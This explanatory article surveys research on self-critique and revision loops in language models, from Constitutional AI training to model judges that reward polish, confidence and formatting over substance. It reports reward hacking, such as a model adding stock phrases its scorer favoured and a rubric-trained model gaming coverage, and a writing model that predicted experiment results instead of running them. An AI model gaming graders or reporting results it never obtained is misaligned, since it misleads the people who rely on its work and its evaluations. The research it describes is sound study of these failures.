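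Each training example contains the user's request and the revised answer but leaves out the original answer and the critique, so the next model learns to give the better answer straight away. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 requests, drawing a principle at random each time. They then trained a new model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

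In a later stage, a model chose the less harmful of two answers according to one of the principles. Bai and colleagues trained a scoring model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to reward a model for answers that scored well. Human ratings still determined what counted as helpful.

### What four rounds of criticism changed

Bai and colleagues scored each draft with models trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell, as expected when a model stops assisting with illegal requests. When they read the drafts, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and later ones made only small improvements. They also warn that high scores from these models are less reliable, so the steady rise in harmlessness may overstate how much the later revisions helped.

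The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, even from the largest model, though the revisions were still generally less harmful. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store:

| Round | Critique | Change to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer gives practical advice on committing a crime | Tips on stealing give way to advice against it and a mention of food banks |
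| 2 | The answer is "perfect" | "Against the law" becomes "illegal", and food banks now "help cover the cost of groceries" |
| 3 | The answer should point out that theft is illegal, and discourage it more strongly | It adds that theft harms people, and a plea not to commit a crime |
| 4 | Talk of illegality may be too intense for young children | It no longer mentions that theft is illegal |

Only the first round dealt with a serious fault. The third critique was a request for a point the draft already made, and the fourth was about children, whom nobody had mentioned. All four revisions are acceptable answers, so the later rounds did little damage here, but the loop had no option to keep a good answer unchanged.

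Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models did better with critiques, but large models scored about the same either way. The researchers kept the critiques because reading them might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. Critiques may have made little difference for large models because the revision instruction already told the model to remove harmful content. People or models had written all the requests to provoke harmful answers, so the fault was usually present and of a familiar kind. A loop that works on these answers may do much worse on an essay with an unknown fault in its argument.

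Crowdworkers judged the model trained on the revisions less harmful than the helpful model that had written them, but more harmful than a model trained on human labels for harm. After reinforcement learning, they judged it less harmful than both. But with too much training, it began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful requests. It had learned to produce wording that the scoring model rated highly, whether or not the answer needed it.

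Models now do much more of this work. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, data that models write, rate and filter has become key to the later stages of training, partly because models from GPT-4 onwards are much more reliable judges than earlier ones. Some laboratories have described training models specifically to find or repair faults, as DeepSeek did with its mathematics model and Cohere with its translation model.

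### How a loop could drift towards polish

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a model judge's score into three parts:

```
judge's score = true quality + bias + noise
```

The bias term is whatever the judge rewards apart from quality, such as length or flattery. A loop has gone wrong if a growing bias term raises the score while quality stays the same or falls.

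In the library paragraph, the Saturday figures might support evening opening instead of Sundays. Suppose repairing that argument would add two points of quality, but the reviser notices the problem only one time in ten. Smoothing the sentences adds one point of bias every time. The average revision then gains 1.2 points, 1.0 of them from polish.

For a loop to drift in this way, several things have to be true:

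1. The grader gives extra credit for polish when the substance hasn't changed.
2. The writer's revisions add the kind of polish that the grader likes.
3. The critic overlooks deeper faults, much as people overlook mistakes in what they have just written.
4. The loop acts on the score, for example by keeping the draft with the higher score or training on it.
5. No person, test or independent grader corrects the result.

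If one model does all three jobs, the same preferences could easily, though not inevitably, affect its writing, criticism and grading. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that further training made small models' writing more predictable but barely changed how much they preferred predictable writing when judging.

### Essays that improved only for the judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested five rounds of revision on 23 college application essays, with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as both author and judge. The judge gave comments and marks out of ten for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. People with a background in the humanities also marked the essays, using the same guide. Three people read each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

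GPT-3.5 and the human readers gave the original essays similar marks, but GPT-3.5 gave its own revisions much higher marks than the readers did. In the last round, the readers' marks fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Conventions were the only quality that kept improving according to both. For depth, details and style, the readers saw no further gains after the first revision, or saw the essays get worse in the last few rounds.

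This looks like drift towards polish, but preferences shared by the author and judge can't fully explain it. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 mark each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, its marks stayed close to the human ones. The gap between model and human marks was clear when the author and judge were given the same history, and wider when that history was longer. When they were given different amounts, the gap was no longer statistically significant. With so few essays, a smaller gap could have remained undetected, but marking each draft in a fresh conversation seems a simple precaution.

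GPT-4 also overrated its essays in the middle rounds, but human marks for its later versions rose. The study shows that a judge's marks can diverge from human marks, but because both models are now very old, it doesn't show how often this happens with current models.

### The translation that GPT-4 marked as perfect

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured what they call self-bias, the average difference between the score a model gives its own output and the true score. Their translation tests gave a perfect translation 0 and subtracted 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major error, down to a minimum of −25.

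One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer did. GPT-4 first translated it as a sentence about four rats without diabetes that had developed it. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "at this point" to "currently" and then "presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated". It raised its own score from −11 to 0. The human score was −11 both before and after the revisions, because the translation still referred to four rats and still got their medical history wrong.

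The models' average overestimate of their own Yoruba translations also grew over ten rounds, from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4 and from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini. The human rater found no measurable improvement in quality, although automatic measures of fluency and clarity rose, as in the literary translation study.

Some of this growth was built into the procedure. The loop accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the overestimate grew whenever an accepted revision was no better. Picking the highest score also favours answers that the grader overrates by chance, even if it has no bias towards polished writing. When Xu and colleagues had a small Llama model choose its best translation from 32 attempts, it overestimated the winner by 20.9 points, compared with 8.8 for a single attempt. A developer who trains a model on its own top-rated answers runs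 the same risk.

Another test provides better evidence that models favour their own style. GPT-4 and Gemini initially underrated translations by a different system. After paraphrasing the translations, each model rated them more generously, although their scores on an automatic measure of quality had fallen.

The translation improved greatly when GPT-4 received accurate comments from a separate program that had access to a correct translation. The program gave the location, type and severity of GPT-4's errors, but not the corrections. After two revisions, the translation had the mice, their age and their recovery right, and its human score was −1. GPT-4 could evidently translate the sentence once its errors were pointed out.

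### Which faults in a paper the revision repaired

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a scientific conference in which DeepSeek models wrote, reviewed and revised papers. The simulation also included 100 papers by human researchers. Papers with an average score below 6 went back for revision along with their reviews.

After one revision, the average score of the rejected model-written papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09, and that of the rejected human papers rose from 5.66 to 6.02. Some increase was likely anyway, because only low-scoring papers went back for revision.

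People then checked 22 of the model-written papers against the faults in their reviews. They set aside 56 faults that editing could not have fixed. Of the other 174, the revisions had improved 81, or 47 per cent. Li and colleagues see this as support for the higher scores, and it does show that the loop repaired some real faults. But more than half of the fixable faults had not improved, and the model reviewer accepted all the model-written papers by the following round.

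Polishing the wording alone could also raise the scores. When a model reworded two-fifths of the text of human papers, with instructions to preserve the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This gain of 0.25 is about two-thirds of what the rejected human papers gained from a full revision.

The model reviewer accepted 78 per cent of the model-written papers and 49 per cent of the human-written ones. To save time, the writing model had predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. In the 15 pairs where the reviewer most favoured the model's paper, people chose the human paper 57 per cent of the time and the model's 33 per cent. These pairs were the most likely to contain reviewing mistakes, so people might agree with the reviewer more often on the other pairs.

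### Do current judges reward style over substance?

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine learning papers in a more confident and a more cautious style, with instructions to preserve the science. Six models then reviewed them. These are the results for three of the reviewers, in per cent of papers:

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
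|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 15.1 | 10.1 |

The other three reviewers also preferred confidence. But these judges didn't reward every kind of polish, since it made little difference whether the English read like a native speaker's.

The test mainly shows that the reviewers penalised hedging. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and all six reviewers scored them lower than the originals. Only two reviewers scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. Hedging also changes what a paper claims, just as deleting "perhaps" changed the student's claim about self-driving cars. A human reviewer might reasonably mark down authors who sound unsure of their results.

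On the original papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers slightly more than those reviewers agreed with one another. It also favoured confident wording more strongly than any other reviewer. A judge can therefore do well on ordinary papers and still be easy to influence when a writer adjusts the style.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested more directly whether judges notice substance. They wrote 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas, including some that were hollow or flawed but persuasively written. Four general-purpose judges scored the stronger idea higher in only 50 per cent of pairs, and in 55 per cent when the weaker idea had the more persuasive wording. Ties counted as failures, so these figures are not equivalent to guessing. The judges also varied widely. On pairs without added persuasive wording, their averages ranged from 14 per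 cent for an older Llama model to 80 per cent for a small Qwen model.

Prompting the judges to consider the influence of style raised the two averages only to 55 and 57 per cent. A small model that Ji and colleagues trained to identify the style and warn the judge about it raised them to 76 and 90 per cent. *MetaRubric* (2026) tells a grader to require "substantive correctness, not tone, headings, or topical overlap", but these results make it doubtful that such an instruction is enough on its own.

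Formatting can also affect which text a model prefers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content in 73 to 97 per cent of pairs. Two people shown the same 30 pairs preferred the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average.

Replacing an overall mark with a list of specific criteria doesn't stop models from favouring their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that most models acting as judges were more likely to pass their own faulty code than faulty code from other models. On medical conversations, the bias was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy, but several models, including both Claude models, didn't favour their own answers. On a test of following instructions,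 using a panel of five judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

### Critics that help, and checks from outside

Model critiques can be useful even when the model isn't a reliable grader. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models on human-written critiques of summaries. They then asked people to find faults in summaries, some of which contained a deliberate, well-hidden mistake. People who saw eight of the model's critiques found the hidden mistake 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those working alone.

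They also made more valid criticisms, 0.96 per summary compared with 0.62. The proportion that was valid hardly changed (71 and 73 per cent), so people weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested. Most of the extra faults they found were minor, but they also found more of the serious ones. A poor critique wastes a little time when a person reviews it, but it can spoil the next draft in an automatic loop.

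Saunders and colleagues also had models use the critiques to revise summaries. Large models improved their summaries with or without a critique. Critiques seemed to help only when the model produced several and picked the one it rated most helpful. Producing several revisions without critiques and choosing the best may have worked even better. The models could also detect some poor summaries whose flaws they could not describe. Training a better critic may therefore partly mean training a model to describe flaws it can already detect.

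Developers can also grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, an essential fact is worth five points and a helpful style one or two. This limits how much a model can gain from style if the grader applies the criteria correctly. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a model trained with such a rubric also did better according to two judges from other model families that were not given the rubric.

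A rubric can also cause a different kind of drift. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on a rubric for medical consultations raised a model's coverage of the listed items by five points, while the appropriateness of its answers fell by 28. Two judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model, one of them in nearly every pair. The trained model had learned to include more of what the rubric counted, rather than to polish its answers, and it met patients' needs less well as a result.

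*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for drift by grading a model every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger one from another family. If the training judge's scores rise while the other judge's fall, the model is probably learning to produce whatever the training judge scores highly. A judge that always scores too high by the same amount can't produce this pattern. But if both judges favour confident wording, both scores will rise as the writing becomes more confident, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. All six reviewers in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment favoured confident wording, so a judge from another company may not be independent enough.
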